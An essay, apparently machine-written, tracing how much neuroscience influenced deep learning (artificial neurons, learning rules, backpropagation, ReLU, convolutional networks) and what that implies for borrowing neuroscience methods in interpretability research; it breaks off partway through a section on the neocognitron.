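# How much neuroscience shaped deep learning, and what that implies for interpretability

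## The claim of influence and how to test it

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These programs are artificial neural networks, large arrangements of simple calculations that take their name and much of their vocabulary from the study of the brain. Introductions to the subject usually mention this connection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for example, defines a neural network as a mathematical structure "inspired by the human brain". Researchers who know both neuroscience and deep learning disagree about how far this is true and which parts of neural networks it applies to.

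### What a network computes

The basic element is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function:

$$a = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_i$ the weights and $b$ the bias. The result $a$ is the unit's activation. One common choice of $f$ returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3, the activation is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A "deep" network has many layers.

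Weights typically start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to reduce error. Suppose the right answer in the example was 1. The squared error is then (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. Calculus gives the slope of this error for each weight, which is how fast the error would grow as the weight increased, and training moves every weight a small step down its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.78 and −0.86 and the bias 0.44. The activation is now 1.14 and the error about 0.02. Real training repeats this over vast numbers of examples and, in the largest networks, billions of weights. When there are many layers, backpropagation finds the slopes by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output.

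Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are mostly transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains how they work. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments, so "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward layer of ordinary units processes the result. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both animals and sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A final layer gives a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the error in this prediction, and developers then adjust the model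 further, for instance with human ratings of its answers.

All of these numbers can be inspected, but nobody can read off from them why a model answered as it did. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network represents and computes inside. Neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem, and *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) proposed applying their tools to networks through "virtual brain analytics", with artificial counterparts of single-cell recording, brain imaging and lesions. Interpretability researchers have borrowed neuroscience's vocabulary too. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) compares units that respond to cats, and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, with cells in the human temporal lobe that respond to one landmark or one celebrity. Such borrowing looks safer if networks were modelled on brains. A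 physiologist has some reason to expect familiar responses from the units of a layer that copies part of the visual cortex, but the psychology of attention gives no such reason if a network's "attention" shares only the name. Whether a shared origin makes a method transferable is a separate question, but overstating neuroscience's influence would give people unjustified confidence in what has been borrowed.

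### Driver or loose inspiration

Hassabis, who trained as a cognitive neuroscientist, co-founded the AI company DeepMind, where he and his three co-authors all worked. They argue that deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) both grew out of ideas from neuroscience. Their main reason for looking to the brain is that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is enormous, probably very few of them work, and the brain is the only existing proof that any does. Searching for designs close to the brain's should therefore waste less effort. They add that neuroscience can also validate algorithms, because finding a known one in the brain gives engineers grounds to persist with it even while it performs badly. This is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm came from neuroscience, since the engineers already had it.

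The thesis also claims less than its reputation suggests. Hassabis and colleagues concede that past contributions "rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions". On their account, neuroscience raised questions and supplied first leads towards mechanisms. They are interested in the brain's algorithms and representations, and much less in its wiring.

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, put the claim more strongly, saying that neuroscience has been an "essential driver" of progress in AI. The 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known figures in deep learning. Their case is mostly a list of examples, from the architecture of the digital computer through convolutional networks (the standard image-recognition design for much of the 2010s) and reinforcement learning to attention,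 which they call only "loosely inspired" by the brain. They also answer the familiar remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They reply that pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that aeronautics never aimed at bird-level flight, whereas AI does aim at human-level intelligence. This is a fair argument about what researchers should do next, but it doesn't establish how much they drew on neuroscience in the past.

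There are two reasons to be cautious about this paper's list. The paper calls for investment in "NeuroAI", research at the border of the two fields, so its authors had a reason to include borderline cases. Matthew Botvinick also signed both this paper and the DeepMind paper, so the two are not fully independent. Anthony Zador has since gone further. In a personal statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), he describes the history of AI as one of "borrowing ideas from neuroscience, squinting, and translating them into algorithms".

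Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, took the opposite side in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). Gershman argues that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but ideas flowed mostly from engineering into neuroscience. The main reason, in a passage that the blog essay *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes, is that the structure of a problem constrains its solution more tightly than any fact about brains can. Engineers work on the problem itself, and their solutions often turn out to be good models of the brain. Gershman therefore recommends that researchers look for convergence between engineering and neuroscience instead of inspiration from the brain.

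The essay's example is the Kalman filter, a procedure that estimates a changing state, such as a spacecraft's position, from noisy measurements and updates the estimate with each new reading. Rudolf Kálmán published it in 1960, and NASA engineers adapted it for navigation around the Moon because it met their constraints. In 1995 cognitive scientists found that it predicted how people move their arms in the dark, and in 2007 theorists proposed a neural circuit that could carry it out. In this case, ideas moved only from engineering to the study of the brain. But the filter is not a neural network, an advocate picked the example, and, according to the essay, there is still no conclusive evidence of such a circuit in the brain. The example shows that ideas can move in this direction, but not how often they do.

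A second argument against the "driver" thesis is that recordings from nerve cells do not reveal the principle behind them to someone who has no theory of the computation. The essay takes this point from the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin, who wrote in 1988 that "we must know what to look for in order to recognize it". Lettvin thought that working artificial systems could supply this knowledge, because they show how somebody might design such a process. The difficulty seems real. As The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out, complete knowledge of the connections and weights in ChatGPT has brought no immediate or deep understanding of how it works. The argument rules out reading algorithms straight off the data, but an engineer who is already working on a problem could still read a physiology paper and find the structure that solves it.

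The two camps largely agree about the recent past. Zador and colleagues write that exchange between the fields has become far less common and that the guidance neuroscience still gives often rests on decades-old findings. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) cites a bibliometric analysis suggesting that neuroscience is no longer the field's main guide. At a 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the neuroscientist Ankit Patel said that building powerful models now requires more data and processing power but no further insight from neuroscience experiments. Other speakers there traced machine learning to the architecture of the brain, but they were describing an earlier period, so both accounts can be right.

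Even on the earlier history, "first leads towards mechanisms" and "loosely inspired" mean nearly the same thing. The remaining dispute is about how much those leads contributed, which probably differs between parts of deep learning.

### What counts as neuroscience

Hassabis and colleagues use "neuroscience" "in the widest possible sense", to cover every field that studies the brain, the behaviour it produces, or the mechanisms that link the two, explicitly including psychology. This breadth matters because they call neuroscience instrumental in the rise of reinforcement learning, but the early evidence they offer comes from conditioning experiments, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts a reward or a shock. In a shorter piece from the same year, *AI and Neuroscience*, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) credit the original idea to "theories of animal learning in psychology".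 Zador and colleagues also count psychology as neuroscience, though they don't state a definition. Their citations on this point begin with Edward Thorndike's experiments of 1898, in which he observed animals' behaviour but did not examine their brains.

If the definition of neuroscience is wide enough to include psychology, then symbolic AI drew on neuroscience too, and the claim of influence no longer distinguishes neural networks. Symbolic AI, the older programme of building intelligence from logic and explicit rules, is the usual contrast to neural networks. Blake Richards, in another statement in the volume by Fellous and colleagues, recalls that this programme played down neuroscience but did consider links with psychology and linguistics.

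A usable test therefore has to record the source field separately: neurobiology (cells, circuits and brain areas), psychology (behaviour and mental processes), or something else, such as statistics, physics or engineering. The department where the work took place is a poor guide to its source field. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick observe that much of the key work on neural networks happened in psychology and neurophysiology departments. That may well be true, but calculus used in that work still comes from mathematics.

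### Five kinds of evidence, four verdicts

The first thing to check is what the original paper on a method cites, because later summaries are unreliable and sometimes conflict. For example, Hassabis and colleagues trace max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in a small neighbourhood, to recordings of cells in the visual cortex. The Transmitter's essay on the brain's "exclusive rights" pairs it with lateral inhibition, the damping of a nerve cell by its neighbours. Only the original papers can settle which of these, if either, the inventors had in mind.

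Citations are also imperfect evidence of influence. An author may add one as decoration, and Hassabis and colleagues hold that AI researchers have sometimes drawn on neuroscience "without explicit acknowledgment", which a bibliography can't confirm or refute. Inventors' own accounts in interviews, memoirs and lectures therefore count as evidence too. Because people tend to improve a story when they recall it, the most valuable testimony is the kind that makes the story less appealing, as when an inventor disclaims a flattering connection to the brain.

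Dates are mainly useful for ruling out influence, since a finding cannot have inspired a method that came before it. Zador and colleagues cite a 1997 paper on dopamine among the works that they say inspired reinforcement learning, but when Hassabis and colleagues discuss how the field's central method developed, they cite a paper from 1981. If a finding did come before a method, the dates show only that influence was possible.

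Matching detail is stronger evidence of influence. Two systems that face the same problem may develop the same useful feature independently, but a shared feature with no obvious engineering purpose, or a number taken from an anatomical measurement, suggests copying. The last test is whether the idea could have been reached without neuroscience. If statisticians or control engineers had already reached it, or were about to, neuroscience may have been one source but was hardly essential.

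Taken together, the evidence on a method leads to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct borrowing | The design takes specific features from a neuroscience finding that its inventors cite | An early citation, the right order of dates, and a match in detail |
| Loose inspiration | The brain suggested a goal or general idea; the working details came from elsewhere | Inventors mention the brain, but the mechanism traces to mathematics or engineering |
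| Convergence | Engineers and evolution, or two trained systems, arrive at similar solutions without copying | A demonstrated similarity, reached by separate routes |
| After-the-fact label | Somebody attaches a brain analogy to a method already worked out on other grounds | The derivation stands complete without the analogy |

Different parts of the same method can warrant different conclusions. A claim of convergence is also a claim that brains and networks are similar now, so it requires evidence from the brains and networks themselves, which archival work can't provide.

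Attention in transformers shows why the field needs a classification like this, because four sources describe its relation to the brain in different ways, nearly one for each row of the table. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) states that transformer attention "emulates" covert attention, the brain's ability to shift focus without moving the eyes, which amounts to a claim of borrowing. Zador and colleagues say "loosely inspired". Fellous and colleagues claim a resemblance, calling it "akin to" the way context modulates responses in the cortex. The essay on "exclusive rights" holds that the word "attention" here does not refer to what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by it.

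The von Neumann architecture, the first item on Zador and colleagues' list, is a good first test because it lies outside deep learning and its record is short. In 1945 John von Neumann wrote a report setting out this architecture, which most digital computers still follow. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, a history of the two fields, notes that the report's only citation was to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on networks of idealised nerve cells, and that one chapter discussed whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like. The citation, the dates and von Neumann's opinion that the nervous system was "prima facie digital" all favour influence, although he knew well that brains and computers differ. The design itself counts against influence, because a von Neumann machine keeps its memory apart from its processor and moves data between them, while Fellous and colleagues single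 out the placing of memory and computation together as a core principle of the brain. The architecture could also have come from engineering, since J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had designed the earlier computer ENIAC, were working on the same successor machine for practical reasons. The record supports loose inspiration from neurobiology, already simplified into logic, but not Zador and colleagues' stronger claim that early efforts to build an artificial brain "led to the invention" of this architecture.

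## The artificial neuron and its learning rules

Later neural networks descend from the unit introduced in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), the paper that von Neumann cited. McCulloch and Pitts set out to write the activity of nerve cells in the notation of formal logic. Their paper reflects both McCulloch's training as a neuropsychiatrist and Pitts's as a mathematician. Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* traces how the two came to work together.

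### A nerve cell as a proposition

The paper opens with a summary of the physiology of the day. A biological neuron has a threshold, and when excitation exceeds it the cell sends an impulse whose character depends on the cell and not on the excitation. Nobody knew of a case in which a single synapse (a junction between two cells) had made a cell fire, but impulses reaching enough neighbouring synapses within a quarter of a millisecond could do so. Other synapses inhibited the cell. McCulloch and Pitts reduced this to five assumptions: firing is all or none, a fixed number of synapses must be active together to cause it, the only delay that matters is at the synapse, any active inhibitory synapse prevents firing, and the network's structure never changes. If $x_i(t)$ is 1 when excitatory input $i$ is active at time $t$, and 0 otherwise, then

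$$y(t+1) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i x_i(t) \ge \theta \text{ and no inhibitory input is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With two inputs, a threshold $\theta$ of 2 gives the logical "and", and a threshold of 1 gives "or". An inhibitory input gives "not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that any network without loops corresponds to a logical expression of a certain type, and that any expression of that type can be implemented by such a network. They illustrated this with an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their network, a "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. A "cold" cell fires only if the cold receptor was active on both of the last two steps.

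Logic shaped the model as much as physiology did. McCulloch and Pitts took their notation from Rudolf Carnap, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, and their reference list contains three works of logic and none of physiology. They also proved that several rival accounts of the nerve cell lead to equivalent networks, apart from timing, so they could "make the physical assumptions which are most convenient for the calculus". The main thing they left out was learning. They knew that experience alters nerve cells permanently, but for the proof they replaced a changing network with a fictitious fixed one that behaves the same way, and they warned that this did not explain learning.

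The unit is a direct borrowing from neurobiology, because its threshold, all-or-none output and split between excitation and inhibition all come from findings that the paper's introduction lists without references. It had no adjustable weights, so it could not learn from examples.

### Three ways to change a weight

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a mechanism for the missing part in his book *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). When one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, he suggested, some lasting change makes the first more effective at firing the second. Hebb put this in words, and later writers turned it into a formula:

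$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y$$

Here $x$ is the activity of the sending cell, $y$ is the activity of the receiving cell, and $\eta$ is a small step size. This was a conjecture about the brain, not something physiologists had observed. Nine years later, Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, still described memory storage as subject to "a vast amount of speculation".

Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described the perceptron as a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine". A retina of sensory points feeds a set of association units through random connections, and these feed the response units. An association unit fires if its excitatory inputs minus its inhibitory ones reach a threshold. Each unit also has a "value", the strength of its output, which rises when the unit is active. Rosenblatt compared three versions. In one, active units gain value at the expense of inactive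 ones, as if cells competed for metabolic supplies. In all three, value changes with activity and not with the size of an error, so this early learning rule is close to Hebb's.

The rule that textbooks now call the perceptron rule belongs to the error-correction procedures that Rosenblatt treated at length in a later book:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i$$

The target $t$ and the output $y$ are each 0 or 1, so the weights change only after a mistake. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights separates two classes of input, the procedure finds such a setting after a finite number of mistakes.

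Rosenblatt's debts are easy to establish because he listed them. In his 1958 paper, he names Hebb and Friedrich Hayek (the economist, who also wrote on psychology) as the most suggestive theorists, though he complains that writers of their kind were "far from rigorous". In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he calls his unit a "direct descendant" of McCulloch and Pitts's and says that he began by looking for a mechanism to explain Karl Lashley's evidence that memories are spread across the brain. A perceptron, he wrote, is "first and foremost a brain model". An interview with a rival, the engineer Bernard Widrow, quoted in Liu's *Backstory of backpropagation*, supports this. Widrow recalls urging Rosenblatt to drop the random first layer and wire the pixels straight to the adjustable weights. Rosenblatt kept the random layer, on the grounds that the human retina is built that way.

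Rosenblatt therefore borrowed the perceptron's units and wiring directly from neurobiology and psychology. The error-correcting rule was only loosely inspired by these fields. He did assume that reward and punishment affect which connections form, but subtracting the actual output from the desired one goes well beyond that assumption. The random layer, which he defended on biological grounds, did not last.

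Widrow took the opposite approach. With Marcian Hoff at Stanford he built Adaline, a machine the size of a lunch pail with a four-by-four array of switches for entering patterns. As Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, explain, the operator set a pattern, read the error from a meter and adjusted 17 gains (one for each switch, plus a constant), each by the same amount and in whichever direction reduced the error, until the error reached zero. In modern notation the rule is

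$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - s)\,x_i, \qquad s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

This looks almost the same as the perceptron rule, but the error uses the sum $s$ before the threshold. Because $s$ changes smoothly with the weights, while a thresholded output jumps between two values, the squared error has a slope to follow. Widrow and Hoff describe the average squared error as a bowl-shaped surface and search for its lowest point with gradient methods that they credit to numerical analysts. They compare the ideal solution to Norbert Wiener's work on filters, which separate signals from noise.

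They call the circuit a neuron because it bears "some resemblance" to a model of von Neumann's. The derivation of the learning rule needs nothing from biology, so for the rule the name is an after-the-fact label. The circuit does have an indirect link to biology, through von Neumann back to McCulloch and Pitts. Widrow said in the interview that Liu quotes that he wasn't modelling nature but "trying to do some engineering."

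### What backpropagation adds

These rules work when somebody can supply a unit's correct output. They fail for a hidden layer, which lies between input and output, because nobody knows in advance what its units should do. Rosenblatt tried to get round this in a section of his 1962 book titled "Back-Propagating Error Correction Procedures". According to Liu, his method assigned errors to hidden units by rules of thumb. The name is still used, but the method is not.

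A very small network shows what the modern method does. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit, with no biases, and each unit simply passes on its weighted input. The input $x$ is 1, the first weight $w_1$ is 0.5 and the second weight $w_2$ is 2. The hidden activation $h$ is then 0.5 and the output $y$ is 1. The target $t$ is 0, and the error is half the squared difference, $E = \tfrac12 (y-t)^2 = 0.5$. The chain rule gives

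$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = (y-t)\,h = 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = (y-t)\,w_2\,x = 1 \times 2 \times 1 = 2$$

The first line is the Widrow–Hoff rule with its sign reversed. Backpropagation adds the second line, which passes the output error back through $w_2$ to calculate how much the first weight contributed. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.3 and 1.95, the output falls to 0.585, and the error falls to about 0.17.

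A Hebbian update with the same step size would raise both weights by 0.05, because each connects two active units. The output would rise to about 1.13, further from the target. The update would be identical if the target were 10, since the target does not appear in Hebb's formula.

Working backwards is attractive in a large network mainly because it saves computation. An engineer could estimate each slope by changing one weight slightly and running the network again, but a million weights would need a million extra runs. Griewank (2012) shows in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that working backwards gives every slope at once, using a small multiple of the computation in a single run, however many weights there are. The multiple is three when counted in multiplications.

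### Several inventors, mostly outside neuroscience

*Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes backpropagation as essentially equivalent to reverse-mode differentiation, a general numerical technique that independent researchers invented several times. According to Griewank's history of the technique, Seppo Linnainmaa, then a student in Helsinki, said he had the idea in a Copenhagen park in 1970. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, and he wanted to know how much each rounding error affected the final answer. Tracing these effects backwards through the calculation is the same procedure as tracing an output error back to each weight. A chemical engineer named Ostrowski had used it about five years earlier to model industrial processes, and circuit designers used a version in the 1960s.

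Control theory had a method closely related to backpropagation. To steer a rocket or a car well, an engineer needs to know how a small change now would affect the efficiency of the whole journey. Lev Pontryagin's school calculated this with a second set of equations, solved backwards from the end of the journey. Liu argues that a slight generalisation of this method, which control theorists knew well in the 1950s, would have given backpropagation. The mathematics supports this claim, though it is easier to make with hindsight.

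Linnainmaa did not present his method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. He can claim priority, but almost no influence on neural networks. Paul Werbos has a stronger claim to both. According to Liu, Werbos developed backpropagation in 1971 and struggled to publish it until about 1982, after which neural network researchers took it up. Griewank also says neural networks motivated Werbos's 1982 paper.

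The version that made the method famous came from the parallel distributed processing group, cognitive scientists who modelled thought as activity spread over many simple units. David Rumelhart, a psychologist and one of its leaders, described his route in a 1995 interview that Liu quotes. He knew that Rosenblatt had tried to send errors backwards without "a very principled way of doing it". He started from the Widrow–Hoff rule, an engineer's formula, and pretended that the hidden units were linear so that he could extend the rule to them. He then made them nonlinear again, using smooth curves. He recognised the result as gradient descent only afterwards. Rumelhart acknowledged the precedents in control theory but said that he hadn't known about them.

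Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams cite no neuroscience in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Their four references are to Rosenblatt's book, Minsky and Papert's critique of perceptrons, a variant of the method by Yann LeCun and a longer chapter of their own. They chose a weighted sum for their "neurone-like units" because it makes the learning procedure much simpler, and say that any output function with a bounded slope will work.

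Their contribution was to show what the hidden units learn. In one experiment, they trained a network to complete statements about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as "Colin has-aunt ...". They trained it on 100 of the 104 possible statements, and it got the other four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input revealed who was related to whom. But the team found from the weights that one hidden unit mainly separated English from Italian people, another coded a person's generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. They had shrunk all the weights slightly during training so that the weights that stayed large would be the useful ones, which made the network easier to interpret. They also referred to the units' "receptive fields", in quotation marks, borrowing the physiologist's term for whatever stimulus drives a cell. This was early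 interpretability work, done before the field had that name, and it used neuroscience's vocabulary even though the network's training method did not come from the brain.

Imitating biology may even have delayed that method. Backpropagation uses the slope of each unit's output, but an all-or-none unit has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the slope is undefined. Widrow recalled that he would have given his "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation but that his units all had sharp thresholds. In the mid-1980s Geoffrey Hinton, Rumelhart's collaborator, asked about ten students to help program backpropagation. All of them refused, and one of their objections was that "real-valued neurons are totally unrealistic". These are recollections, and Liu's own first guess about the delay is bad luck, but they show researchers rejecting a working method partly because it didn't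 resemble the brain.

Nothing in these records indicates that the algorithm itself drew on neuroscience. Its use in neural networks was at most loosely inspired by the brain. Researchers wanted to train layered networks of simple units because they were interested in brains and minds, but the methods they used came from calculus, numerical analysis and engineering.

### The weight-transport problem

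Rumelhart and colleagues ended their paper by saying that the procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains". The small network shows one reason, since the slope for its first weight was 2 because the second weight was 2. If the network were a chain of nerve cells, correctly adjusting the first synapse would require information about the strength of a different synapse further along. Impulses normally travel one way along a nerve fibre, so the error would need a return path whose strengths stayed matched to those of the forward path as learning changed both. Neuroscientists call this the weight-transport problem. Backpropagation also has separate forward and backward passes, and it isn't obvious how a continuously active brain would keep them apart.

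Rumelhart and colleagues nevertheless thought it worth looking for more biologically plausible forms of gradient descent. One line of work focuses on pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. They receive ordinary input near the cell body and feedback from other areas on distant branches called apical dendrites. If teaching signals arrived on those branches, the cell could keep them separate from its ordinary input. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017) presents a computer model based on this idea, in which learning depends on how the signals in the dendrites differ between two phases. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) presents a model in which each dendrite computes an error locally, as the difference between excitation from above and inhibition from neighbouring cells, so the error doesn't have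 to be delivered separately.

Models like these show that such learning could work, but not that brains use it. Testing this in an animal is difficult because nobody knows how a given cell contributes to a skill, so nobody knows which way its activity should change. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided the problem by designing a task in which they set each cell's contribution. They picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in each of six mice and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, activity in the other rotated it away, and the mouse got sugar water for reaching the target within 28 seconds. For each cell, the team recorded calcium signals, a marker of activity, near the cell body and far up the dendrite.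 They then calculated how much larger or smaller the dendritic signal was than expected from the signal near the cell body.

In all six mice, the dendrites of the first group were relatively more active while the error was shrinking, and those of the second group while it was growing. If the brain broadcast one teaching signal to every cell, both groups should have shown the same pattern. When the team used light to switch on inhibitory cells that damp the dendrites, the difference between the groups disappeared and learning suffered. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences quotes its senior researcher, Mark Harnett, calling it the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals.

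There is good evidence for neuron-specific signals but much weaker evidence for backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed the rate at which the error changed, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues say that their results also fit target propagation, a rival scheme that gives each layer a desired activity instead of an error. They add that the signals may not be instructions for changing synapses at all. Damping the dendrites also made the cells less active overall, which may partly explain the loss of learning, although the team reset the task's target to allow for this. They also leave open whether errors pass from layer to layer. Weight transport becomes a problem at that step, so the experiment doesn't show how a brain would solve it.

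Even a perfect match between backpropagation and a brain recording from the 2020s would be convergence rather than influence, because Linnainmaa had the backward calculation in 1970 and the 1986 paper made it popular. Here backpropagation influenced neuroscience, by giving researchers a precise account of what a teaching signal might look like.

### Rectified linear units

The output function has its own history. By the 2000s most networks used smooth S-shaped curves, either the logistic sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1, or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which runs from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces the curve with two straight lines:

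$$f(s) = \max(0, s)$$

Kunihiko Fukushima, who later invented the neocognitron, had used this function in 1969 in a layered network for detecting visual features. The network's design drew on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. The function became popular much later. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) argued for it on biological and engineering grounds.

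Their biological argument for the ReLU rests on two observations. Studies of the brain's energy use suggest that only 1 to 4% of its neurons are active at any moment, whereas sigmoid units with small starting weights all output about half their maximum. And in a standard model of the biological neuron, the firing rate is zero until the input reaches a threshold and then rises. A tanh unit responds to an inhibitory input with a negative output, as large as its positive output for an equally strong excitatory input, but a firing rate can't be negative. Unlike a real neuron, a ReLU has no maximum output, but cortical neurons seldom reach their maximum firing rate.

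The engineering argument for ReLUs is that they weaken error signals less than sigmoids do in deep networks. Backpropagation multiplies together the slopes of the units along each path. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so ten layers can shrink an error signal by a factor of about a million, before counting the weights. An active ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, so it doesn't shrink the signal. It also takes less computation because it doesn't require an exponential. Units at zero might block learning, so the team also tried softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU that never reaches zero. The error rates below are for networks trained directly on labelled images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), distorted characters (NISTP) and toys against cluttered backgrounds (NORB).

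| Images | ReLU | Tanh | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43% | 1.57% | 1.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.86% | 52.62% | 53.20% |
| NISTP | 32.64% | 36.46% | 35.48% |
| NORB | 16.40% | 19.29% | 17.68% |

ReLU had the lowest error on all four. Deep networks of the time usually needed preliminary training on unlabelled data, but Glorot and colleagues found that ReLU networks could reach their best performance on large labelled datasets without it. This mattered more in practice than the margins in error, because it saved engineers a stage of work whether or not they cared about biological neurons.

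The resemblance to the brain is loose. About half the units in a newly initialised ReLU network are active, compared with 1 to 4% of neurons in the cortex. With an added penalty on activity, accuracy on MNIST held up until about 85% of activations were zero, which still leaves far more units active than in the cortex. In some networks the team also reversed the sign of half the units' outputs, and they remark that one can see these units either as inhibitory neurons or "simply as a way to equalize activations numerically". The numerical description is enough to explain why the trick works, so the biological one is a label added afterward.

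ReLU itself is best described as loosely inspired by neurobiology. Glorot and colleagues cite particular findings that they say helped inspire their work, a more specific link to biology than Widrow and Hoff could claim for their neuron. But the function was already in use, and a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton had reported promising results with it on images. The biological argument gave researchers a reason to try ReLU in deep networks, and they kept it because of its slopes, speed and error rates.

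## Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Learning rules and output functions don't determine which units should connect to which. In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, and units across the image share the same weights. Zador and colleagues say this design was inspired by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's Nobel-winning work on the visual cortex of cats. The design is the best candidate in deep learning for direct borrowing from neuroscience, because a series of published papers connects the cat recordings to working software.

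### What Hubel and Wiesel recorded

*Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) is based on thorough studies of 45 cells in 24 anaesthetised cats. The two physiologists lowered fine tungsten electrodes into the striate cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Once they had isolated a single cell, they shone small spots of light on the retina to find the cell's receptive field, the region where light changed its firing. Each cell took between two and nine hours to study.

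Cells in the retina have round receptive fields, with a centre that excites the cell and a surround that inhibits it, or the reverse. In the cortex, Hubel and Wiesel found cells whose excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side, often in long strips. One cell had an upright excitatory strip between two inhibitory flanks. It fired strongly in response to a vertical slit of light 1° wide and 8° long in the cat's visual field. A horizontal slit through the same point had no effect, because it covered only a little of the strip and more of the flanks. Such a cell is easy to model as a unit with positive weights along the strip and negative weights on either side.

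Some cells did not fit this description, and these are a main subject of *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962). Of the 303 cells in this larger study, 233 were "simple". A map of a simple cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions roughly predicts how the cell will respond to other shapes. The cell's response collapses if the slit tilts by more than 5 to 10 degrees or moves off the strip. The other 70 cells were "complex", just as selective for orientation but much less selective for position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16° across.

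Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives its input from several simple cells, which all prefer the same orientation but have slightly staggered fields. An edge of that orientation anywhere in the wider region would then excite at least one of the simple cells, and so the complex cell. They had recorded both types of response but had not traced the connections between the cells, and they called the proposal "obviously tentative". They also speculated that cells of a still higher order might respond to a whole form wherever it appeared. The brain would then not need thousands of cells for each form, one for every position.

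### Fukushima's alternating layers

Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, hoped that a network able to recognise patterns as people do would give a clue to how the brain does it. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) addressed this by building Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into the network's layers.

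The neocognitron alternates between layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, and layers of "C-cells", modelled on complex cells. An S-cell detects a particular feature in a small patch. A C-cell receives input from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, and responds strongly if any of them does. If the input is a letter A, for example, an S-cell in the first layer may detect the peak, and a C-cell keeps responding if the peak moves slightly. An S-cell in the next pair of layers responds if the peak and other parts of the letter appear in roughly the right arrangement. After three pairs of layers, each of the 24 final C-cells covers the whole image.

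Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", because later research had found that some complex cells receive signals directly from the relay between the eye and the cortex. He kept the hierarchy as a model of the main flow of information and added higher stages, based on recordings from monkeys showing that some cells responded to shapes as specific as the silhouette of a hand.

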